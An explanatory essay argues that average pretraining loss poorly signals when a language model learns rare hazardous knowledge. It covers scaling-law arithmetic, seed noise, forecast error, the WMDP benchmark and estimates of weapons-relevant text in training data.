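# Why average pretraining loss is a weak signal for narrow dangerous capabilities

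## Pretraining loss and the argument in outline

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They then use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, together called post-training, to turn it into an assistant. During pretraining, developers mainly watch the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a general sample of text.

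Developers and regulators have used that figure, or computing power as a stand-in for it, to decide which models to examine more closely for dangerous abilities. But text that would help someone build weapons or carry out serious attacks (a hazardous domain) is a tiny part of the training data, so a model might learn it while the average loss hardly changes.

### What the loss measures

Models process text as tokens, which are often whole common words and otherwise fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

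Suppose a model is predicting the last word of "The capital of France is Paris" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats. If the probability were 0.9, the loss would be 0.11, and if it were 0.01, the loss would be 4.61. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

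Cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties over many tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, its average loss is 1.80 nats. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or about 6.1 in this example. A model that spread its probability evenly over six tokens at each step would have about the same perplexity.

In that example, one bad prediction accounts for most of the total. Real test sets are too large for one prediction to have that much effect. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, set aside 660 million tokens for theirs. Average loss is the error over all tokens in a general text sample, while domain loss is the same error over held-out text from one subject. If the sample has the same mix of subjects as the training data, average loss is the sum of the domain losses, each weighted by its token share, the fraction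 of training tokens from that subject.

### Scaling laws

People came to rely on average loss because they could predict it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the number of parameters, the amount of data, or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Kaplan and colleagues put the cost at about 6 operations per parameter for each training token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens takes roughly 6ND. The simplest law is

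L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that more compute can't get below, a is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks.

A more detailed version treats parameters and data separately. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one to over 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, then reconstructed 240 of those data points from a published chart, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and arrived at

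L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first term estimates the entropy of text, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach, since even an ideal predictor can't always predict which word a writer will pick. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of data.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats. With ten times as much compute, and parameters and data each increased by a factor of about 3.2, the predicted loss is 1.921 nats. That is a reduction of 0.05 nats, or less than 3%, and it lowers perplexity from 7.2 to 6.8.

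Formulas without a loss floor predict a bigger drop in loss, but still a small one for ten times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss as proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 11%. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all published fits of this kind have an exponent close to that.

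A 3% drop can still matter, because most of the 1.974 nats is floor, which training cannot remove. The part above the floor falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104 nats. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could accompany a significant gain in quality.

Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.026 nats below Gopher's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, including an improvement of more than 7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The model with the lower loss was better, but the loss scale is so compressed that a difference in the second decimal place can matter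 a lot, and one can't tell from the loss which abilities improved.

Scaling laws are also just curve fits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats them as local empirical models whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why cross-entropy follows a power law at all.

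### Why loss became a summary of progress

For developers the appeal is practical. A very large training run is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so they want to know the result in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a scaling law to models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and then, shortly after the big run began, predicted its final loss with high accuracy. (The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training set, so strictly speaking this was a domain loss.)

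Improvements in loss also seemed to carry over from one kind of text to another. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a large scrape of the web, the loss on each fell along with the loss on the original data, with a roughly constant gap. This is real evidence that a single average can reflect how well a model predicts many kinds of text. But these are all broad collections, and loss on a narrow technical subject could behave differently.

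Safety policy has used loss in a similar way. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". It gave cross-entropy loss on a test set as an example of how to track that quantity. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that a model could cross a warning line between two tests and still be short of the level considered dangerous. Loss therefore helped determine when models were tested, though not whether they were judged dangerous. The buffer protects only if dangerous capabilities emerge at a fairly steady pace as loss falls. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), defines its thresholds mostly by capabilities, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic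 technical backgrounds produce chemical or biological weapons.

Loss itself is less useful to regulators. Its value depends on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens, so figures from two companies are hard to compare. Training compute can be compared across companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using compute because it is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the data or the model's design. A developer also can't easily cut compute to get under a limit without making the model weaker. US and EU rules have both used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which extra duties apply.

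### From compute to risk

Such thresholds are based on the reasoning that compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk. Heim and Koessler set out this reasoning and acknowledge that each of these relationships is imperfect.

Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given loss. Loss also depends on how that compute is split between parameters and data, as Gopher and Chinchilla showed. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while usually using around 1% of the pretraining compute. They would still count only pretraining compute, partly because the scaling laws describe pretraining and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

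The link between loss and capability is rougher. Larger models did worse on some tasks, at least until researchers scaled them further. On others, performance jumped, or appeared to jump because the test gave no credit for near misses. How much risk a capability creates depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, then using evaluations of those models to determine which safeguards they need.

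### The three claims

The argument against relying on average loss comes down to three claims.

1. A rare domain barely moves the average.
2. The average therefore cannot show when a dangerous skill arrives.
3. Policy that relies on the average, or on compute as its stand-in, will miss some cases.

Kaplan and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2020, when they warned that "smooth improvements in language model loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared it to economic growth, where the total doesn't show which technologies produced it. They ran no experiment to test the warning.

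The claims are worth keeping separate because any of them could be wrong while the others hold. The claim that a rare domain barely moves the average is mostly arithmetic, but it assumes that the domain's token share is tiny and that what a model learns from hazardous text doesn't help it much with other text. If learning virology also made a model better at predicting medical and chemical text, the effect on the average would be larger than the token share suggests.

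The claim about timing doesn't follow just from a dangerous skill's small contribution to average loss. If every model acquired the skill at about the same average loss, an evaluator could use that loss to tell when the skill had appeared, even if the skill had no visible effect on it. The argument also needs models with similar average loss to differ in what they can do in the hazardous domain, and whether they do is an empirical question.

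The policy claim could fail even if average loss doesn't predict when dangerous capabilities appear. If compute only determines which models get tested, and every dangerous model is also large, then every dangerous model gets tested and the tests can identify the danger. Supporting the claim therefore requires actual or likely cases of dangerous models below the compute threshold, or of models above it that gain a dangerous capability between two tests.

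The strongest opposing view is that dangerous skills depend mostly on general abilities such as reasoning, planning, reading technical material and troubleshooting. Average loss tracks general ability, so on this view it would also track those skills, however rare hazardous text is in the training data.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge with WMDP

Testing these claims requires a measure of hazardous knowledge that researchers can share without spreading the knowledge itself. The usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The published version has 3,668 questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, down from 4,157 in an early version. Each question has four choices, so a model that guesses scores 25%.

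Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after working out how an attacker might use a model. The questions test proxy knowledge, which leads up to, is closely related to or is a component of dangerous knowledge, but is not the dangerous knowledge itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that its experts flagged as sensitive. It kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Two open models, of 7 and 34 billion parameters, got similar scores on the private and public questions, which is some reason to trust the proxy, though the evidence comes from only two models. They scored 65.5% and 76.3% on the public biology questions, and 42.9% and 45.8% on cybersecurity.

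According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps. Because the questions are multiple-choice, a model can also sometimes pick the right option through a shortcut, without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text from training data and so needed a test they could trust. They put together a subset of the biology questions to guard against such shortcuts, along with a fill-in-the-blank version.

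Knowing facts is different from being able to carry out a task, and WMDP measures only factual knowledge. Measuring the ability to carry out a task requires watching people attempt it. Anthropic's 2023 policy describes an experiment that divides people of similar expertise into groups with and without access to the model and compares how often they succeed. The difference in success rates is the model's uplift. These experiments are slow and costly, which is why so much of the research uses question sets.

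The distinction also affects how widely the three claims apply. The case that the average will miss something looks strongest for specialist facts, which may appear in very few documents. The rival view is stronger for whole tasks, because text of every kind gives models practice in planning and troubleshooting. A model can also lack the facts but have the skills to use them. O'Brien and colleagues found that models that had never learned the filtered biology could still use it when it was supplied in the prompt.

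## How little a rare domain moves the average

A rare domain barely moves the average loss. This follows mostly from the definition of an average, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show it.

### The weighted average

Suppose a test sample contains text on several subjects. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for their token shares, and L₁, L₂ and so on for their domain losses. The average loss is then

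L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

If the loss on one domain falls by d nats and nothing else changes, all the other terms stay the same, and the average falls by

ΔL = p · d

If a model's loss on a domain falls by 0.5 nats, the model typically gives the correct next token there about 1.65 times the probability it gave before, which is a large improvement. But if the domain makes up 0.01% of the data, the average loss falls by only 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 nats. Ten times as much compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by about a thousand times that amount.

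A share of 0.01% can still be a lot of text. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 0.01% of that is 140 million tokens. At 1.4 tokens per word this comes to 100 million words, or roughly a thousand books. (The shares in this example are illustrative, because finding the real ones means counting training text.)

Loss can't go below zero, so a domain can lower the average by at most its share of the tokens times its current loss. If a model started at 2 nats per token on the same domain and memorized it perfectly, the average would fall by 0.0002 nats.

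The effect can be much smaller than 0.00005 nats. Most tokens in a technical paper are ordinary English, and only a few state the facts that matter. If one token in a thousand does, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on each of them falls by 4.5 nats, but the domain loss falls by only 0.0045 nats and the average loss by 0.00000045 nats. Domain loss can therefore also be a weak signal that the model has learned a particular fact, because so few of the domain's tokens state it.

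All of this assumes that learning the domain leaves the loss on other text alone. If the loss on everything else falls by s nats, the full expression is

ΔL = p · d + (1 − p) · s

If a domain makes up 0.01% of the text and its loss falls by 0.5 nats, it lowers the average by 0.00005 nats. Spillover that lowers the loss on other text by just 0.00005 nats would double the total, so even slight spillover could account for most of the change in the average. Spillover can also be negative, since a model with limited capacity may get a little worse at other things. An evaluator who sees only the average can't tell which text the change came from.

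### Converting the change into compute

Nats are hard to picture, so it helps to ask how much extra compute would lower the average by the same amount. The refit of the Chinchilla scaling law by Besiroglu and colleagues gives an answer. At Chinchilla's size, the limited number of parameters adds 0.0815 nats to the loss and the limited data adds 0.0752. Suppose compute grows by a small fraction x, split equally so that parameters and data each grow by x/2. The loss then falls by

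(x/2) · (0.3478 × 0.0815 + 0.3658 × 0.0752) ≈ 0.0279x

Setting this equal to p · d gives x = p · d / 0.0279. For a domain whose loss falls by 0.5 nats:

| Token share | Fall in average loss (nats) | Extra compute with the same effect | Extra FLOP at Chinchilla's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 1.8% | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 0.18% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 0.001% | 0.000005 | 0.018% | 1.1 × 10^20 |

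These figures measure how visible the change is, not how much compute the skill takes to learn. Training on general text with 0.18% more compute wouldn't teach a model the domain.

The refit uses runs on models of up to a little over 16 billion parameters, so applying its constants to Chinchilla's 70 billion is an extrapolation. Splitting the extra compute equally looks safe enough, because *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its advice on dividing compute between parameters and data. The slope is less certain. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted, the middle row becomes 0.14%, and Kaplan and colleagues' law, which has no floor, gives about 0.05%. The argument depends only on the figure being a fraction of one percent, which is true of all these estimates.

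The compute equivalent of a given loss difference rises with model size, because a larger model has less reducible loss left and extra compute improves it less. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, a difference of 0.00005 nats is equivalent to about 0.4% more compute under the refit. That's still small, but measured this way, a rare domain becomes slightly more visible as models grow.

### Seed noise

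Two training runs with the same design don't end at exactly the same loss, because developers start the parameters at random values and shuffle the training text. A number called the seed controls both. If changing the seed moves the loss by more than a rare domain does, comparing two models' average losses can't show whether one of them learned the domain.

In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens five times, each with a different seed. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, nearly all of it due to the seed. That is over 50 times the effect of the 0.01% domain and about five times that of the 0.1% domain. The variation between seeds was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes.

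They also estimated that testing on a finite sample causes an error of 0.0006 nats, even with 838 million tokens of test text. This error matters less because much of it cancels when an evaluator tests two models on the same text.

Results are similar for other small models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. Varying only the starting parameters gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so either source of randomness alone produces most of the variation.

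*Straight to Zero* (2025), which repeated runs of a 111-million-parameter model with five seeds, describes the variance as "remarkably low" except at the highest learning rates. It was low enough for comparing learning-rate schedules, which was the paper's purpose, but detecting a change of 0.00005 nats is much harder.

Detecting a rare domain's effect on average loss could take many training runs. Suppose we trained many models with the domain and equally many without it, then compared the mean losses of the two groups. With a standard deviation of 0.00267 nats between runs, a difference of 0.00005 nats would be two standard errors from zero only after about 23,000 runs in each group. For the 0.1% domain, each group would need about 230 runs.

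The main weakness of this comparison is that all three measurements come from small models, and seed noise in the largest models could well be lower. The noise would have to be over 50 times lower than Ajroldi and colleagues found to match the effect of the 0.01% domain.

A developer watching a single run has no second seed to compare with, but faces a different problem because the loss keeps falling for ordinary reasons. By the refitted formula, training Chinchilla on another 2.5 billion tokens of general text, on top of its 1.4 trillion, would also lower the loss by 0.00005 nats. The developer can't tell from the curve whether a drop of that size came from more general training or from progress on one rare subject.

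Seed noise affects benchmarks as well. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, with eight seeds. Their accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly from seed to seed, even when the order of the data stayed fixed, while their perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. So models with similar loss can get quite different scores, but some of that difference is probably noise in the benchmarks, which are often hard for models of this size, rather than a real difference in ability.

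### Forecast error

A developer could instead compare a model's final loss with the loss that a scaling law predicted, and investigate further if the result is unexpectedly low. This only works if the prediction error is smaller than the change in average loss that comes from improvement in the rare domain.

Ajroldi and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of up to about one billion parameters and used them to predict the loss of 1.7-billion-parameter models. With the Chinchilla formula, the typical error was 0.0174 nats. A newer formula from *Skaling* (2026), which lets the effects of parameters and data interact, reduced it to 0.0056 nats, which is still over 100 times the effect of the 0.01% domain.

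Forecast errors can grow with longer extrapolations. *Meta Models* (2026) tested several forecasting methods on Delphi, a set of 88 training runs with a shared recipe. It fitted the methods to 81 runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and used them to predict the loss of the seven larger runs, the largest of which used 10^23 FLOP. A plain Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149 nats on average, and an earlier forecast by the Delphi team was off by 0.0182. The best method, which corrected the Chinchilla fit with a machine-learning model for tabular data, had an average error of 0.0093 nats. On the largest run its error was 0.032 nats, about 640 times the effect of the rare domain.

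Part of the trouble is that a Chinchilla-style law has five constants, and quite different sets of constants can fit the same training runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the law to each of four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended all of the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146.

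Part of that spread comes from imperfect optimisation, which a better search could remove. But on a synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible and still disagreed by a factor of about 75. When fits disagree that much, it is impossible to detect an effect equivalent to 0.18% of compute.

Average loss is still precise enough for what developers mainly use it for, which is checking whether a run is broadly on track and whether a change to the training recipe is worth keeping. At Chinchilla's size, a difference of 0.0027 nats corresponds to about 10% more compute.

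### How abrupt learning can add up to a smooth curve

A skill can change greatly and suddenly while the average barely moves. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory in which this happens all the time. They suppose that models learn in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum could be a fact, a skill or a small algorithm, and a model either has it or lacks it.

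The theory adds two assumptions. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law, so that the chance of a piece of text calling on the kth quantum is

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a wherever text calls on it. Learning the kth quantum then lowers the average by (b − a) · p_k, which is the same share-times-fall product as before. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss b on text that needs any of the others. Adding those up gives

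L_n ≈ a + c · n^(−α)

where c is a constant. This is a power law with a floor, the same shape as the scaling laws that people observe. Each quantum produces a sudden drop, but there are so many of them, and the later ones are so rare, that their sum looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies they could set. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether a particular group of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest less than 0.006%. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They began to get each one right at a fairly sharp point, while the mean loss followed a power law.

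A network that hasn't learned the rarest subtask can only guess, so its loss on it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Learning the subtask would bring that loss near zero, but the subtask is so rare that the mean loss would fall by only about 0.00004 nats, close to the figure for the 0.01% domain.

The artificial task shows that the mechanism is possible, but the results for real language are messier. Michaud and colleagues also measured loss on about 10 million individual tokens, using several openly available Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary. The loss dropped sharply at one model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several quanta. This is a reasonable guess, but it makes the theory harder to refute. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data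 Distribution* (2024) presents a later theory in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel rather than in a strict sequence.

### What happens to individual tokens

Studies that track single tokens during training have also found many changes in loss that don't show up in the average. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times and followed its loss on one million tokens in context. The loss on the whole corpus fell smoothly, but the loss on individual examples often dropped or rose suddenly, and models sometimes got much worse at an example they had previously predicted well.

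The five runs had different seeds but showed similar peaks and dips on the same examples, which suggests that these weren't just noise. An example's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other examples. Models also learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them. If that pattern extends to whole subjects, models should learn rare ones later and less stably.

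In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a model of about one billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and measured its loss on roughly 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion training tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of the held-out tokens, fell for 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%, so the notable gains came from about a quarter of them. The model had already been pretrained and was switching to a narrower subject, so the proportions could be quite different in a run from scratch.

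Both of those studies used small models, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, used over 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token to estimate when the model mainly learned it. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned later, following an approximate power law. They could closely reconstruct the slope of the average loss curve from the distribution of these learning times, using the same shape for every token's drop in loss.

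This is the best evidence so far that something like the quantization picture holds at a realistic scale, but there are reasons for caution. An S-shaped curve includes a step, so fitting one to every token will tend to find steps, and Wang and colleagues present the curve as a simple description rather than an exact law. The steps also belong to single tokens in particular contexts. A dangerous task would require knowledge from a great many tokens, which a model could acquire at different times, so the skill as a whole might improve gradually.

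### What the arithmetic leaves open

Multiplying a domain's share of the data by the fall in its loss gives the effect on the average loss, but it doesn't show whether the model learned a skill. A fall of 0.5 nats in a domain could come from learning the facts or from picking up the field's jargon and citation style, and the average would fall by the same 0.00005 nats either way.

Rarity also makes a skill harder to learn. In one version of their theory, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, so a quantum that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much training data. The small share of training data that makes a hazardous domain invisible in the average loss might also stop the model from learning it. Only experiments can show how few examples are enough.

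Average loss could still be informative about rare skills despite this arithmetic, since models might all acquire a given skill at about the same average loss. The quantization model implies this if models always learn quanta in the same order, because you could then infer from a model's average loss how many quanta it has learned, and so which rare skills it has. Chang and colleagues' finding that separate runs learn the same examples in similar ways also suggests this.

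But the five runs all used the same data. Suppose two developers train similar models, and one raises a domain's token share from 0.001% to 0.01%. Under the minimum-examples assumption, that developer's model would learn the domain's skills after a tenth as much training. The change affects fewer than one in ten thousand of its training tokens, so the two models' average losses could stay almost identical throughout training.

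## How much pretraining text carries weapons-relevant knowledge

The 0.01% token share in the arithmetic so far was only an example. Estimates based on real training text range from about 0.03% to about 9%, a factor of 300, mostly because researchers count different things.

### Three definitions

The widest definition of weapons-relevant text covers everything written on a subject like medicine or biology. Nearly all of this text is harmless, for example patient leaflets, school textbooks and news about vaccines.

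A narrower definition covers proxy text, which contains the kind of knowledge WMDP tests. O'Brien and colleagues say they could be fairly open about their data because this knowledge isn't unsafe in itself.

The narrowest definition covers only text that would itself help an attacker. The argument about average loss mainly concerns such text, but no public count of it seems to exist. Counting it would take experts who can recognise it, and a count detailed enough for outsiders to check might also show them where to find it.

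### Medicine in educational web text

The best figures for how much pretraining text covers a given subject come from a study of medicine, a harmless proxy domain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. A document classifier labelled 18% of the documents as medical, and a method for labelling individual tokens marked only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. If those documents are of average length, the medical tokens in them make up about 9% of all tokens (0.18 × 0.5).

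Counting only documents labelled medical leaves out medical text scattered through other documents. Rathi and Radford found that 37% of all documents were more than 10% medical, so at least 19% of documents passed that threshold without being labelled medical. Only about 23% contained no medical tokens. The true share with none is probably higher, because the token classifier flags some non-medical tokens as medical. At one false alarm per thousand tokens, a typical thousand-token page about gardening would appear to contain a medical token.

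A count of documents can therefore be too high, because it includes the ordinary English in a medical article, or too low, because it misses the medical paragraph in an article about something else. Models can also learn from scattered text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

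The 9% figure probably doesn't hold for the web as a whole. Rathi and Radford chose educational pages because, in early experiments, even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. The figure also depends on their definition of medicine, which includes virology, immunology and human physiology but excludes epidemiology, public health and psychiatry.

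### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues searched a much larger collection for proxy text in biology. Their main pretraining data was 500 billion tokens of English web text, in about 410 million documents. The final stage of pretraining, called annealing, used 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, more specialised text, in 89 million documents.

The researchers began with about 15,000 papers that the WMDP team had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to appear in general text, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. To exclude terms that were too common in ordinary biology, the researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences across their labelled papers were in proxy papers. This left 6,178 terms.

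The keyword filter flagged every document that contained two or more of its terms. It flagged 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

A classifier then scored the flagged documents. It was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a document contained proxy knowledge. Its training set included most of the labelled papers, versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and about 60,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. Adding the classifier meant that 4.96% of annealing documents were removed, instead of 9.36%.

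The 4.96% partly reflects O'Brien and colleagues' decision to err on the side of removing too much. They set the cut-off at 0.0105, so the filter removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it even a 1% chance of containing proxy knowledge. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same classifier removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the web documents. For the web text, the 0.5 cut-off flagged one-ninth as many documents as keywords alone.

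Llama's labels allow a rough check on the 0.94%. Llama labelled about 75,000 web documents that the keyword filter had flagged, including those held out for testing, and it labelled about 8,500 of them (11%) as proxy text. If the sample was representative, proxy text makes up about 11% of the 8.42%, or roughly 1% of all web documents. The two estimates aren't independent, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels. Still, they suggest that around nine in ten keyword-flagged documents were false positives.

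### False alarms and misses

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the keyword filter on documents with known labels. It caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were proxy text. That share fell to 44% when they added web documents labelled by Llama to the test. It would be even lower on the open web, where proxy text is rarer than in the test, which was more than a third proxy text.

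When hazardous documents are rare, most of the documents a classifier flags tend to be false alarms. Suppose 0.01% of documents are hazardous, and a classifier catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It would flag about 1.01% of the collection, roughly a hundred times the true share. A classifier's count of rare text is therefore useful only if its false-alarm rate is far below the share being measured.

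Labelling enough of the training data to measure error rates on it would be very hard, so O'Brien and colleagues instead looked at a few randomly chosen annealing documents that the filter had removed even after the classifier had reviewed them. Many were biomedical, virology or public health papers, but the sample also included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled software. The researchers acknowledge that their false-alarm rate is probably high.

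This makes 8.42% a reasonable but not strict upper limit for biology proxy text in that web data. The 98% catch rate comes from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and a list of technical terms could miss documents that discuss the same material in plainer language.

The filter also targeted only biology. Including text on chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks would raise the total. The classifier's training data even included documents on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text to keep.

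### The size of a specialist library

The WMDP team's collection of biology proxy papers gives another sense of scale, since it shows how much text experts gathered on the subject. It has 24,453 documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on it to test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge they had filtered out. Their two passes through the collection totaled 305 million tokens, so it contains about 150 million, or roughly 0.03% of the 550 billion tokens in their full training run.

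The 0.03% figure compares the size of the collection with the size of the training data, and doesn't measure how much of the training data is made up of these papers. Some of the papers may be missing from the training data, and others may appear several times. There is also a lot of similar text outside the collection, such as reviews, abstracts and lecture notes. That text, along with false positives, could explain much of the gap between 0.03% and the classifier's 1%.

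The comparison shows that thousands of specialist papers can make up a tiny share of a modern training set. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 to make the WMDP questions and datasets, which cover only proxy knowledge. That gives some idea of what a more careful count would cost.

### What developers have published

AI companies are best placed to count hazardous text because they have the training data and some already filter it. They have published little that would help an outsider estimate its share of pretraining text.

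Anthropic has given the most detail. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored pretraining documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a cut-off, and trained new models on the rest. They report the cut-off and the effect on the models' test scores, but not the share of documents removed.

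Their work shows how hard it is to validate such a count. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write some by answering WMDP questions for the harmful examples and ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions for the harmless ones. The two best classifiers had F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

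However, when Chen and colleagues filtered real data with those two classifiers together, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model with no filtering. Using only the less accurate classifier worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones. If so, a high F1 on synthetic documents is weak evidence of how accurately a classifier counts real ones. The harmful examples were answers to WMDP questions, so the test measured how well the classifiers recognised proxy text.

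OpenAI has published less. In documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers who report such filtering don't say how much data they remove. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright worries.

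Developers of models trained on biological sequences have been more specific about what they exclude. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open's data excludes a large set of viral proteins. Exclusions are easier to define when each sequence comes from a known organism. Web pages have no comparable label, and a single page can mix harmless and hazardous material.

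### Documents, tokens and the training mix

The loss arithmetic depends on the share of tokens, which even a perfect document classifier wouldn't directly measure because documents vary so much in length. In the annealing data of O'Brien and colleagues, web pages averaged about 1,220 tokens, while items from the collection of scientific papers averaged about 370. The filter removed 4.96% of documents, which would make up about 11% of the tokens if they were all typical web pages, but only about 3% if they were all typical items from the scientific collection.

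Longer documents are also more likely to contain two keywords, and the classifier flagged a whole document if any part of it crossed the cut-off. Flagged documents are therefore probably longer than average for their type, so counting documents would understate their share of tokens. But much of the text in a flagged document may be off topic, as Rathi and Radford found for medicine.

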